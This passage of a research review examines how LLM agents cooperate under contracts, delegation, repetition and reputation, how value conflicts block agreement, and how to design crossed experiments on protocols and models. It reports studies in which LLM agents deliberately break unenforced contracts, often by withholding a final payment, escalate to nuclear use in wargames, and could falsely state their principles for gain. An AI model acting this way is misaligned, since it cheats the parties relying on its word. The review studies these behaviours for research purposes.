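The simulation also cannot show whether the agreements would last. Its measure of litigation risk is a language model's estimate from the transcript. These estimates matched those of legal experts fairly well, but the experts were guessing too. One warning sign is that when all the agents were accommodating, 97% of mediations succeeded, yet the parties were less satisfied than compromising agents (53 out of 100, compared with 59). The Maryland researchers could look up who came back to court. To test this with LLM agents, an experimenter would have to keep the simulation running after the parties accept, with payments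 falling due and each agent free to withhold them.

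## Contracts, delegation and repeated dealings

A mediated agreement can still fail if one party gains by breaking it. A customer may keep the goods and not pay, or one army may stay at a border after the other has withdrawn. A designer can change the rules so that each party does better by keeping the agreement, either by making promises binding or by letting past conduct affect future dealings.

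### Changing the prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer 2. Promising to cooperate doesn't help, because it doesn't change the payoffs.

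A delegation mechanism is a published rule that chooses moves for every party that hands it the decision. Suppose the rule cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. The table shows what a player earns.

| Own move | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

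Delegating is at least as good as any other move whatever the other player does, and strictly better if the other player delegates too. A player can therefore delegate without trusting its opponent. The mechanism must cooperate only when both players delegate, because otherwise a player could defect against a lone delegator and get a payoff of 3. Tewolde and colleagues call this mechanism "mediation", but it makes moves for the players who delegate, whereas the mediators in earlier sections could only recommend terms.

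A contract changes the payoffs instead. Suppose both players sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator 2.

| Own move | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Defect | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |

Cooperating is now better by one point whatever the other player does. Any payment above 1 would make cooperating better, since a player gains exactly 1 by defecting. If both cooperate, neither pays anything.

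Repetition can also make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose there is an 80% chance of another round after each one, which gives five rounds on average, and the other player cooperates until someone defects and then defects for good. Always cooperating earns 5 × 2 = 10 points on average. Defecting from the start earns 3 points in the first round and 1 point in each later round, for an average total of 7. Always cooperating does at least as well as defecting from the start if the chance of another round is at least one half. A reputation system extends the same idea to players who keep changing partners, by showing each new partner how a player has treated others.

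Tewolde and colleagues consider games that have an equilibrium, meaning an outcome that no player can improve on by changing only its own move, and another outcome that every player prefers. They prove that in any such game, contracts and delegation can sustain the preferred outcome as an equilibrium. If another round is likely enough, so can repetition, and so can reputation with sufficiently detailed histories.

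However, universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. The contract takes effect only if everyone signs, so a player who expects the other to refuse gains nothing by signing. A player who expects the other to defect gets 1 whether it delegates or defects, so it has no reason to prefer delegation. The theorem shows only that self-interested agents can cooperate under these rules.

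### Six models in four games

Tewolde and colleagues had six LLMs play every combination of opponents in four games, with three repetitions of each. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They made more than 50,000 decisions. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise its own points and gave the moves neutral labels such as "A0".

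In the contract and delegation conditions, each agent proposed a contract or a delegation rule, all the agents voted on the proposals, and they played under the winning one. The experiment therefore tested whether agents could write useful rules as well as follow them.

The scores below run from 0, the payoff when everyone defects, to 1, the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models with higher payoffs gradually took over the population.

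| Mechanism | Average | Lowest-earning model | Highest-earning model | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | −0.13 (GPT-4o) | 0.14 (GPT-5.2) | 0.02 |
| Reputation, detailed histories | 0.23 | 0.09 (Gemini without reasoning) | 0.32 (Qwen) | not calculated |
| Reputation, simple histories | 0.32 | 0.20 (Gemini without reasoning) | 0.40 (Qwen) | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.50 (GPT-4o) | 0.65 (Gemini without reasoning) | 0.99 |
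| Delegation | 0.70 | 0.24 (GPT-4o) | 0.87 (Gemini with reasoning) | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.45 (GPT-4o) | 1.14 (Gemini without reasoning) | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games and earned the least. The same models cooperated far more under contracts and delegation. Their written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs, so the outcome improved without the models needing to become more altruistic.

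The differences between models are harder to interpret because the scores measure how much a model earned, not how often it cooperated. A model can score above 1 by collecting payments from others. Claude averaged only 0.56 under contracts because of one game, in which it earned less than it would have if everyone had defected. Its result in that game also varied widely between repetitions. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts.

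GPT-4o scored low under delegation because it often failed to delegate. Sometimes it recognised that delegating was the best move but still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable".

Without a mechanism, selection eliminated the more cooperative models, and the average fell to 0.02. With repetition, delegation or contracts, it reduced the share of models that failed to use the mechanism, and cooperation became almost universal. This is encouraging because companies will tend to replace agents that earn less. But the simulation only changed the shares of six existing models, so it could not produce a new agent trained to find a loophole in a contract. Tewolde and colleagues leave such agents to future work.

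The ranking of the mechanisms also depends on the game. Putting the results for each game on the same scale gives these averages:

| Game | None | Reputation, simple histories | Repetition | Delegation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
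| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Most of the lead that contracts have over delegation comes from the public goods game. In that game, each of three players decides whether to contribute to a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. A player who contributes 1 gets back only 0.5, so each would rather let the other two contribute. A contract can penalize only the free rider. In repeated play, a player can punish a free rider only by withholding its own contribution, which also hurts the third player. This is probably why repetition works poorly here.

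In the trust game, an investor decides how much to entrust to a partner, who decides whether to share the returns. Repeated play worked best in this game, even though nothing bound the players. A designer may not need a contract if two agents expect to deal with each other for a long time.

### Why reputation worked so poorly

Reputation was the weakest mechanism, and giving agents more information made it weaker. Simple histories showed an agent what its partner had done in recent rounds. Detailed histories also showed how the partner's earlier opponents had behaved towards others. In theory the extra detail should help, because it lets agents distinguish a partner that defected to punish a cheat from one that is a cheat itself.

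The agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history yet. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected. In the public goods and traveller's games, all the models except Gemini defected in 50% to 100% of first rounds, so records of defection appeared early.

The length of the relationship also had the opposite of the expected effect. In the prisoner's dilemma with simple histories, cutting the chance of another round from 90% to 70% raised the average score from 0.32 to 0.54. An agent that was protecting its reputation should have cooperated less, because it could expect fewer future rounds.

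Other work suggests that language models also judge reputations badly. According to *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026), cooperation in groups is stable if members help only when everyone in the group has a good reputation, but current models are too forgiving to enforce this rule. That seems to conflict with the harshness of the agents in CoopEval, but labelling another agent good or bad is a different task from deciding whether to risk one's own points on it. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies public gossip as an alternative, among agents who never meet the same partner twice. A short public judgement may be easier for an agent to use than a nested record of who did what to whom. CoopEval's reputation game would be a convenient place to test this.

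Tewolde and colleagues contrast their result with a 2001 experiment by Dufwenberg and others, in which people tended to give more under indirect reciprocity than under direct reciprocity. They note that indirect reciprocity in the earlier experiment meant receiving help and then helping someone else. This differs from rewarding a stranger for a good record, so the contrast is only weak evidence that people and LLM agents respond differently to reputation.

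### Agreements and fines among people

Better evidence about people comes from experiments on shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared agreements without sanctions, sanctions without agreements, and both together.

*Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) describes experiments in which eight people repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment and a common pool, whose returns fell if the group invested too much. The group earned the most with 36 tokens in the pool, but self-interested players would together put in 64 and earn 39% of the possible gain. Some groups could talk face to face, but nobody enforced what they agreed. In other groups, members could pay a fee to fine one another. The table shows the share of the possible gain that groups achieved when each person had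 25 tokens.

| Condition | Gain | Gain after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 21% | 21% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| Discussion before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Fines without discussion | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, fines imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| Discussion, fines chosen by the group | 93% | 90% |

Fines without discussion did more harm than good, because people used them so heavily that the cost exceeded the benefit. Agreements without fines worked well, even though in game theory non-binding talk cannot solve a dilemma like this one, since overusing the pool remains each player's best choice. People also needed more than knowledge of the best strategy. When another researcher, Moir, told players how many tokens would earn the group the most, their behaviour changed for only one round.

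The groups that voted to adopt their own fines did best, reaching Ostrom's 93%, but they may have been more cooperative to begin with. Randomly imposing the same fines on half of the groups that wanted them would show how much of the gain came from the fines themselves.

In CoopEval's contract condition, LLM agents also chose their own rules and achieved a similarly large gain. But they could not talk freely, and the software collected every payment. CoopEval therefore cannot show whether LLM agents would keep an agreement that nobody enforced.

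### Agreements that nobody enforces

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated catering business. Over 11 weeks, a customer made payments and a supplier bought ingredients and delivered meals. Neither had to do what the contract said. In the main test, an LLM agent played one side of 180 prewritten contracts against a program that kept to the contract until the agent broke it.

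The models were newer than CoopEval's, and they often broke contracts with this cooperative partner. As suppliers, Gemini 3.6 Flash did so in 16% of games, GPT-5.6-Sol in 29% and Claude Opus 5 in 42%. As a customer, GPT-5.6-Sol did so in 90% of games, usually by withholding the last payment after receiving all the goods. Making contracts easier to fulfil did not solve the problem. A preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning classed about 94% of customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 56% of suppliers'.

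How trustworthy LLM agents look compared with people depends on whether broken agreements are counted by turn or by contract. In Ostrom's experiments, people broke their agreements 25% of the time after one discussion and 13% of the time when they could talk before every round. Those rates appear to count individual decisions. Counted by turn, the LLM agents broke their contracts about 4% to 17% of the time while the other side was complying. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but on this measure the agents look no worse than people. Counting by contract can give a much higher rate, because an agent that complies on every turn except the last has still broken the contract.

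When the last payment is due, the customer has nothing to lose by withholding it, much like an agent that knows a wargame is about to end. The customer could not withhold the payment if they had to deposit it with a third party before the last delivery.

Sajja and colleagues instead changed the agents' instructions. Telling agents not to break contracts first, or telling them they would deal with the same partner again, cut the breach rate to between 3% and 13%. With both kinds of instruction, customers' earnings fell to about what an honest program earned, and suppliers' earnings fell well below that. An agent's owner therefore has a financial reason to leave such instructions out, so other parties shouldn't rely on their being there.

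Contracts and delegation both need something outside the agents to carry out the terms. In CoopEval, the software did this perfectly and at no cost. Two companies could use a court or a payment service, but there may be no one who can make two governments in a nuclear crisis pay. Ostrom's groups enforced their own agreements with fines. This worked because members could see what everyone had invested and the experimenters deducted the fines.

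### When agents misread the contract

Enforcing a contract is not enough if the agents misunderstand what they agreed to. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents cross a board of red and blue squares, each of which cost one chip of its colour. One agent had mostly red chips and the other mostly blue, so they often needed each other's help. An agent could promise to pay for its partner's later moves, but without a contract it could break the promise. Across six models, agents failed to keep 32% of these promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

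In one condition, the agents negotiated a contract that listed specific squares, and the software transferred the chips automatically. Joint rewards rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. In another condition, the contract stayed in ordinary language, and a separate model read the negotiation on every turn to decide whether the contract covered a move.

The ordinary-language contracts did worse than no contract on boards where neither agent could finish alone. Both agents reached their goals in 46% of those games, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with the automatic one. Both kinds of contract covered roughly 1.3 squares for each agent, but each agent needed help with two. The agents still had to trade for the rest, but those with ordinary-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many trades. They cited the contract in 94% of their refusals, even though it did not cover enough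 squares.

The models in this experiment are weak by late-2026 standards, and most played each board only once under each type of contract. Newer models might read the terms more carefully. Still, the result suggests that an enforced agreement is not always better than none, because an incomplete one can discourage the bargaining that would have filled its gaps.

On boards where only one agent could finish alone, automatic contracts raised the weaker agent's reward by 68% but gave the stronger agent no significant gain. A strong party therefore has little reason to sign one. CoopEval avoids this problem because every player in its four games does better when all cooperate than when all defect, and its theorem requires an outcome that every player prefers.

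### When a party will not accept payment

A contract with side payments works only if the recipient values the payment. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the lone cooperator's 2 points make up for being exploited. Suppose instead that a party regards the payment as worthless, because it will not sell the principle at stake, but would still mind having to pay. The payoffs then look like this:

| Own move | Other cooperates | Other defects |
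|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 1 |

The contract still removes the incentive to exploit a cooperator, since the payment cuts the reward for doing so from 3 to 1, below the 2 for cooperating. But it no longer protects a party that cooperates alone, so each party will cooperate only if it expects the other to.

Delegation does not have this weakness, because it transfers nothing between the parties. Each only has to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But they must still agree on what counts as cooperation. Two companies that want to end a price war can easily define it in a rule. This would be much harder for the two hospitals with opposed principles for allocating intensive-care beds, because each may regard the other's idea of cooperation as wrong.

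## Conflicts over values and over what counts as fair

Most methods for settling disputes assume that each party will make concessions if offered enough in return. They fail when a party will not compromise on a principle whatever it is offered, like the hospitals in the dispute over intensive-care beds. Evidence from people suggests that offering something in return can also backfire, because some people find the offer itself offensive.

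### When a better offer hardens opposition

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. All of them opposed the compromises they were asked about. Moral absolutists, who rejected any trade no matter how much it would benefit their people, made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly 80% of the refugees.

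Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. These are the versions of one deal for settlers:

| Version | Terms |
|---|---|
| Basic deal | Two states; Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no Palestinian refugees |
| Material offer | The basic deal, and the United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years |
| Symbolic concession | The basic deal, and Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them |

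Material offers reduced anger and support for violence among people who were not absolutists, but increased both among absolutists. Absolutists reacted the same way when the extra benefit was a life free from the threat of war, so the problem was not just that money seemed like a bribe.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. The basic deal already kept refugees out of Israel, so the Palestinian concession gave settlers nothing material. Yet it cut by about three-quarters the odds that an absolutist settler would strongly support a violent response. Israeli concessions roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust among absolutist students. The concessions did not make people more confident that the deal would work, so these effects probably did not come from peace seeming more likely.

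Leaders made similar demands in interviews in 2006. Ghazi Hamad of Hamas wanted Israel to apologise for the events of 1948 before any talks on the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, said Israel could deal with Hamas once Israel felt that Hamas had recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state.

The survey measured reactions to hypothetical deals, and someone who is furious about a proposal on paper might still accept it in practice. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* reports a more hopeful result. In representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians, both groups preferred 55 of 256 possible deals to the status quo. The most popular deals offered practical benefits such as freedom of movement and prisoner releases, but they also included recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people, which is close to one of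 the concessions that angered absolutist students. Both results could be right, because Ginges and colleagues chose groups at the centre of the dispute, and a deal that most of a population accepts can still provoke the people most likely to fight it.

### When the parties cannot agree on a procedure

If the parties won't trade, a designer might offer them a fair procedure instead, such as a vote or a ruling by a neutral panel. But people with strong moral convictions often judge a procedure by whether it produces the outcome they believe is right.

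*The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka et al., 2021) describes an experiment in which half the participants read that vigilantes had killed a criminal defendant before his trial, and half read that the state had executed him after a fair trial. Participants who were sure of his guilt thought his death equally fair in both cases, and those sure of his innocence thought it equally unfair. The trial made a difference only when his guilt was unclear. In another experiment, people who read about a legal decision that violated their moral convictions were more likely to steal the pen they had borrowed to fill in the questionnaire.

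Moral disagreement can also prevent people from choosing a procedure in the first place. Skitka, Bauman and Sargis (2005) studied groups whose members disagreed about an issue. *Activating an integrative mindset improves the subjective outcomes of value-driven conflicts* (Schuster, Harinck and Trötschel, 2022) reports that strong moral attitudes in that study reduced goodwill towards people on the other side and made it harder for the groups to find a procedure for settling the issue.

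This is a problem for any claim about protocol effects. An experimenter who compares Π with Π′ imposes both on LLM agents that cannot refuse to take part, whereas two governments or two hospitals have to agree to a protocol before it can help them. CoopEval came closer to real conditions by having agents propose and vote on their own contracts, but its agents were only trying to earn points. Researchers could test whether agents get stuck at the same stage as people by giving them opposed principles and asking them to choose the rules for settling the dispute.

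### Preparing people for a value dispute

Mediation works less well in disputes about values. *Between a rock and a hard place* (Illes, 2021) cites a study by Bercovitch and Houston in which mediation succeeded in 70% of disputes over resources but only 50.4% of disputes over ideology. Mediators also disagree about what to do. Illes and two colleagues interviewed 19 Dutch mediators, who named 15 techniques that might do harm in a value conflict. Mediators in the same group were using nine of them.

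One disagreement is over whether the parties should discuss their values at all. Talking may help each side understand the other, or it may remind them how far apart they are. Druckman, Broome and Korper (1988) compared three conditions in *Value Differences and Conflict Resolution*. Some pairs discussed their values before negotiating, some negotiated over their interests separately from their values, and some negotiated over interests that followed directly from the values, without first doing an exercise to understand those values.

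Both approaches led to more resolutions and a better negotiating climate than the third condition. Pairs who had discussed their values first were also more cooperative than pairs who had set them aside. Negotiating over interests that depend on values nobody has discussed seems to be the worst choice.

The discussion may have helped by making the negotiators like each other, rather than by clarifying their values. In *Value Differences and Conflict Resolution: Familiarity or Liking?*, Druckman and Broome (1991) simulated talks between groups resembling the Greek and Turkish communities in Cyprus. Lowering either the negotiators' familiarity with each other or their liking for each other made them less willing to compromise.

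Harinck and Druckman (2017), in *Do Negotiation Interventions Matter?*, tested three short interventions with 127 pairs. Half of the conditions framed the dispute as one over resources and half as one over values. Before negotiating, some pairs thought positively about each other (other-affirmation), some had their shared identity emphasised, and some considered the downsides of the dispute. A control group received no intervention.

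Value disputes generally produced lower joint outcomes than resource disputes, but they produced higher ones after other-affirmation. Stressing a shared identity did not help. Harinck and Druckman suggest that affirmation made negotiators less defensive about their opinions and more attentive to their own interests. This attention can improve the joint outcome because negotiators who know what they want can trade a minor issue for a major one, while those defending a principle may treat every issue as major. The experiment had only about 16 pairs in each of its eight conditions, so the reversal needs replication before anyone relies on it.

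The follow-up, Harinck and Druckman's *Values and interests* (2019), varied whether the affirmation was explicit or implicit and whether the mediator was directive or facilitative. Implicit affirmation with a directive mediator gave the best joint outcomes. Explicit affirmation with a facilitative mediator also seemed to do well, though the evidence was weaker. How well a mediator's style works may therefore depend on what the parties did before the session. All four combinations included affirmation, so comparing them cannot show how much affirmation added.

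Schuster and colleagues tested the effect of advice by asking 253 people to play the manager of a travel company and agree with a rival on four hotel sites out of twelve. A program played the rival. Some participants read that their company cared about sustainability, and others read that its customers wanted nightlife. Half of each group then read a prompt encouraging them to be collaborative, curious and creative.

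The table shows satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 7, for the people who reached the best available deal. The trade-off score covers all participants. It divides the other side's gain from a person's offers by that person's own loss from them. A score above 1 means the offers created joint value.

| | Satisfaction, no prompt | Satisfaction, prompt | Trade-off score, no prompt | Trade-off score, prompt |
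|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainability (values) | 4.79 | 5.22 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Nightlife (profit) | 5.47 | 5.32 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

The prompt made people in the sustainability group happier with the same deal, but it did not improve their offers. They also proposed more sites that neither side wanted, 2.68 out of 8 compared with 1.71 in the nightlife group. Choosing such a site leaves both companies worse off than letting each have the sites it cares about most, even though it can look like a fair compromise. Experimenters would miss this problem if they counted only agreements, and would conclude that the prompt had solved it if they measured only satisfaction.

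### Two fair agents that fail to cooperate

Values can also divide agents that want to cooperate. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied what they call normative disagreement, in which agents agree they should cooperate but follow different principles for choosing how.

An invented story illustrates their simplest game. Two clinics share a mobile scanner. Each week, their agents choose a schedule at the same time, without talking. If they choose different schedules, the scanner stays idle. The numbers are extra patients scanned.

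| Choice | Clinic 1 | Clinic 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose schedule A | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Both choose schedule B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Different schedules | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that wants to help as many patients as possible chooses A, while one that wants the worse-off clinic to do as well as possible chooses B. Both standards are impartial, since neither favours a clinic because of whose it is. But if each agent keeps to its own standard, nobody gets scanned.

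The agents can fail this way even if neither is selfish. Suppose Clinic 1's agent cares about the worse-off clinic and Clinic 2's agent cares about the total. Each then chooses the schedule that is worse for its own clinic, and the scanner still stays idle.

Punishment increases the losses from the disagreement. Suppose each agent treats the other's choice as cheating and responds by withholding staff the following week, which lowers the other clinic's payoff by 1. Both clinics get 0 in the first week and −1 in every later week. After ten weeks their joint total is −18, compared with 40 under schedule B and 50 under schedule A. A retaliation spiral can start this way without hostile intent, because each agent believes it is enforcing fairness against a cheat.

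Stastny and colleagues observed mistaken punishment of this kind in a more complex game, where two agents move around a grid collecting coins. The agents can collect some coins only by working together. Always working together gives the highest total but benefits one agent more. An agent that cares about equality therefore expects the disadvantaged agent to take some coins alone. An agent that cares only about the total can mistake taking coins alone for defection and punish it.

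The agents in these experiments were small programs trained by trial and error, not language models. Separately trained agents typically cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where only one outcome looks like cooperation. In the scanner game and the unequal coin game, separately trained pairs did slightly worse than agents trained together if they shared a standard, and much worse if their standards differed. Tests based on the prisoner's dilemma can therefore make agents look better at cooperating than they are.

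### Accepting more than one standard

Stastny and colleagues' remedy gives each agent a set of acceptable fairness standards. When its counterpart makes an unexpected move, the agent first checks whether the move fits a different standard. If it does, the agent picks again at random from its own set instead of punishing. It punishes only moves it classes as real defection.

Suppose Clinic 1's agent accepts both standards but starts with B, while Clinic 2's agent insists on A. If Clinic 1's agent redraws after every mismatch, it has an even chance of choosing A each time, and the scanner stays idle for two weeks on average. After that, the agents choose A every week. In the experiments, coordination failed only when the agents had no standard in common.

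However, a flexible agent is easy to exploit. If Clinic 1's owner knows that Clinic 2's agent accepts both standards, the owner can tell its own agent to insist on A and collect 4 a week instead of 2. Clinic 2 then gets 1, which is still better than the 0 it would get by being equally stubborn. Being stubborn in the scanner game therefore helps only if the other agent gives way, whereas in the contract negotiations by Klein and colleagues, a strict voter did better whatever the other side did.

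The protocol could choose between the schedules with a shared coin toss. Clinic 1 would then average 3 and Clinic 2 would average 1.5. This maximises the product of the two payoffs (4.5, compared with 4 for either schedule alone), which is another respectable standard of fairness. But on average the clinics would scan fewer patients than under A, and the worse-off clinic would get less than under B, so an agent committed to either of the original standards could object. Like the groups that could not agree on a procedure, the parties may disagree about the rule for resolving their disagreement.

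LLM agents could explain their standards to each other, which should make it easier to tell a principled move from a selfish one. But the explanation may be false. Clinic 1's agent can say that it cares about the total number of patients when it only wants the 4. One check would be to swap the clinics' payoffs halfway through the game. An agent that really cares about the total would still choose A and accept the smaller share, whereas a selfish one would start arguing for equality.

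### Training models to negotiate between personas

In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to resolve value conflicts by talking. They used another model to generate 1,100 dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposed personas, such as one that follows strict protocol and one that improvises. Two copies of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, took opposed personas and discussed a dilemma for up to seven rounds. The researchers instructed each copy to stay true to its persona while taking account of the other's aims.

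A separate model decided whether the negotiators had agreed on a concrete plan. If so, it scored the final answer from 0 to 5 on an ideal called Collective Agency, which combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Failed negotiations scored 0. Training then increased the likelihood of the kinds of dialogue that led to high scores.

Agreement rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. On new dilemmas with random sampling, a judge model preferred the trained model's resolutions to the original's in 63% of comparisons. Another version, trained on Collective Agency without negotiation, was preferred to the original in only 42%. Training a model to follow an ideal apparently does not teach it to settle disputes about that ideal, and may make it worse at this.

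The agreement rate is a poor measure of success here. Failed negotiations received no reward, so the training rewarded giving in as well as finding a better solution. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may reflect premature compromise. They did not test the parts of their method separately, so the gain could come from negotiating, from seeing many dilemmas or from the training algorithm.

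In one of the paper's examples, a therapist's client confesses to a crime that somebody else is in prison for. One persona wants to protect confidentiality, and the other wants justice for the prisoner. The trained model proposes guiding the client to confess voluntarily, and the judge praises this as a realistic synthesis. But the two principles conflict only if the client refuses, and the answer quoted in the paper does not cover that case. Adding "the client has refused" to the dilemma would test whether the personas can resolve the conflict.

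The gain from this training comes from changing the model rather than the protocol. To measure the protocol's effect, an experimenter could keep the untrained model and have a mediator draft the plan. Comparing this setup with the trained model would show whether a better procedure can replace the training.

### Assigned and held values

The personas reached agreement about 91% of the time even before training. The model may be good at finding solutions, or it may treat a persona as only a mild preference and drop it when the conversation turns cooperative. If the second explanation is right, persona experiments provide little evidence about disputes between parties who will not give way.

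In earlier experiments, the effect of an assigned character varied widely. Making the simulated advisers in Lamparth and colleagues' wargame pacifists or sociopaths changed little, but telling every party to compete made most mediations fail in the simulated Chinese civil disputes. Instructions about how to negotiate may affect a model's behavior more than descriptions of what it believes, though the two experiments differed in many other ways.

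People also role-play in experiments. Schuster and colleagues assigned values to their participants through an invented company's code, and those people still proposed more middle-ground sites and were less satisfied than the nightlife group. An assigned value can therefore reproduce some features of a value conflict in people, but it is unclear whether it also reproduces the anger of the absolutists in the West Bank.

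An experiment with LLM agents could test this by adapting the survey by Ginges and colleagues. In the dispute over intensive-care beds, one group of agents would be told to strongly prefer equal treatment, and another would be told never to trade it away. The other hospital would propose a rule based on years of life saved, on its own, with a gift of ambulances, or with a public statement that equal treatment is a legitimate principle. The experimenter would also vary the number of ambulances.

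If an agent merely values its principle highly, it should give the principle up for enough ambulances. If it refuses every offer but stays equally calm throughout, it is following a rule. It would resemble a human absolutist only if larger gifts made it more likely to threaten or walk out and the public statement made it less likely to. The experimenter should count threats and walkouts instead of angry words, because Claude's angry messages in the jersey dispute never led it to walk away.

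Even a perfect match would be ambiguous, because language models were probably trained on text about sacred values and may imitate the reaction associated with a religious or political dispute. An invented principle with no history, such as a rule that a resource must never change hands on an odd-numbered day, would reduce this problem. The experimenter could also reword the persona, move it far back in a long conversation, or make the agent lose something by following it. If the value disappears under such changes, it is a weak stand-in for one that people would fight over.

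Researchers could also test an instruction against a disposition the model acquired in training, such as many models' resistance to helping with serious harm even when a user tells them to. If an agent defended a trained principle for fifty rounds but gave up an assigned one after three, researchers should study lasting value conflicts using trained differences between models rather than personas.

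Researchers have tried some methods for resolving human conflicts on LLM agents, including mediation in the civil disputes and private reflection in the wargames, but those experiments did not compare value disputes with interest disputes. The Habermas Machine dealt with questions of right and wrong, but the disputants were people. In the persona training, the closest thing to one of these methods is the instruction to consider the other side's aims. Some of the mediators Illes interviewed ask for similar perspective-taking. Anantaprayoon and colleagues did not test the effect of this instruction separately.

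Other-affirmation would be easy to add to the same setup. Before negotiating, each agent would list good qualities of the other party that have nothing to do with the dispute, while agents in a control group would write an equally long list of neutral facts. People seem to benefit from other-affirmation because they feel less need to defend their opinions. An LLM agent may have no such need, but the friendly text would remain in its context and could still change its replies. The experimenter would have to check whether the final plan respected both principles, since an agent that has just praised its opponent may give in.

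## Separating the effect of the protocol from the effect of the model

Testing other-affirmation on one language model shows only whether it works on that model. It might do nothing for a second model and make a third more stubborn. To find out how much protocols matter for AI agents in general, researchers have to test every combination of several protocols and several models on the same dispute. Statisticians call this a crossed design.

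### Crossing protocols with models

With five protocols and five models, a crossed design has 25 cells, and each cell needs many runs. The scenario, instructions and private information stay the same throughout. The result of any run is then a sum of five parts:

Y = overall average + model effect + protocol effect + interaction + chance

Averaging over the models gives the protocol effect, and averaging over the protocols gives the model effect. The interaction is the part of a particular model's behavior under a particular protocol that these two effects don't explain.

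In this invented example, the figures are the share of runs that end in violence.

| | Free talk | Single negotiating text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | −40 points |
| Model B | 40% | 80% | +40 points |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 0 |

The protocol moved both models by 40 points, but in opposite directions, so the averages show no effect. Testing only one model would also be misleading, because a researcher would conclude that the protocol prevents violence if they tested model A and that it causes violence if they tested model B. The effect depends on the model, so researchers should publish each model's result before averaging.

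Models can respond very differently to the same change in conditions. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) had six models play in five languages, with payoffs multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Differences between models explained 44.8% of the variation in cooperation. The interaction between model and payoff scale explained another 19.1%, several times as much as payoff scale alone. Payoffs are part of the parties' valuations, not the protocol, but the effect of a protocol could also depend on the model.

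Some published experiments already vary both the protocol and the model to some extent. In CoopEval, adding contracts changed the average score by about 0.7, as did switching from the lowest-earning to the highest-earning model under contracts. In DPBench, the effect of the protocol depended on the model, since taking turns ended deadlock for only some of the models. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports that rules about communication, order and matching can change collective outcomes even when preferences, payoffs and agent identities stay fixed. It recommends labelling every simulation result with its rules as well as its model. None of these experiments measured escalation between hostile parties.

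Among studies of escalation, the Greenland game in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* comes closest to testing each model under each protocol. It combined eight models with several framings of the dispute. All eight escalated more when the prompt raised the possibility of American coercion. In the English-language games, a prompt that stressed international law and self-determination returned escalation nearly to its original level. But the framings changed what the agents read about the crisis, not the rules of the exchange, so the game does not measure the effect of the protocol.

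Even a complete crossed design cannot show whether protocols matter more than models in general, because the answer depends on which protocols and models the experimenter includes. A protocol that rewards surprise attacks would make protocols seem to matter more, and an obsolete model that cannot follow the rules would do the same for models. The fairest choice is probably to test protocols that someone might adopt and models in current use, with both selected before the first run.

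### How many runs it takes

Suppose 95% of runs end in nuclear use under the old protocol, about the rate in *AI Arms and Influence*. An experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the protocol has no effect (5% significance). For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard approximation for the number of runs in each condition is

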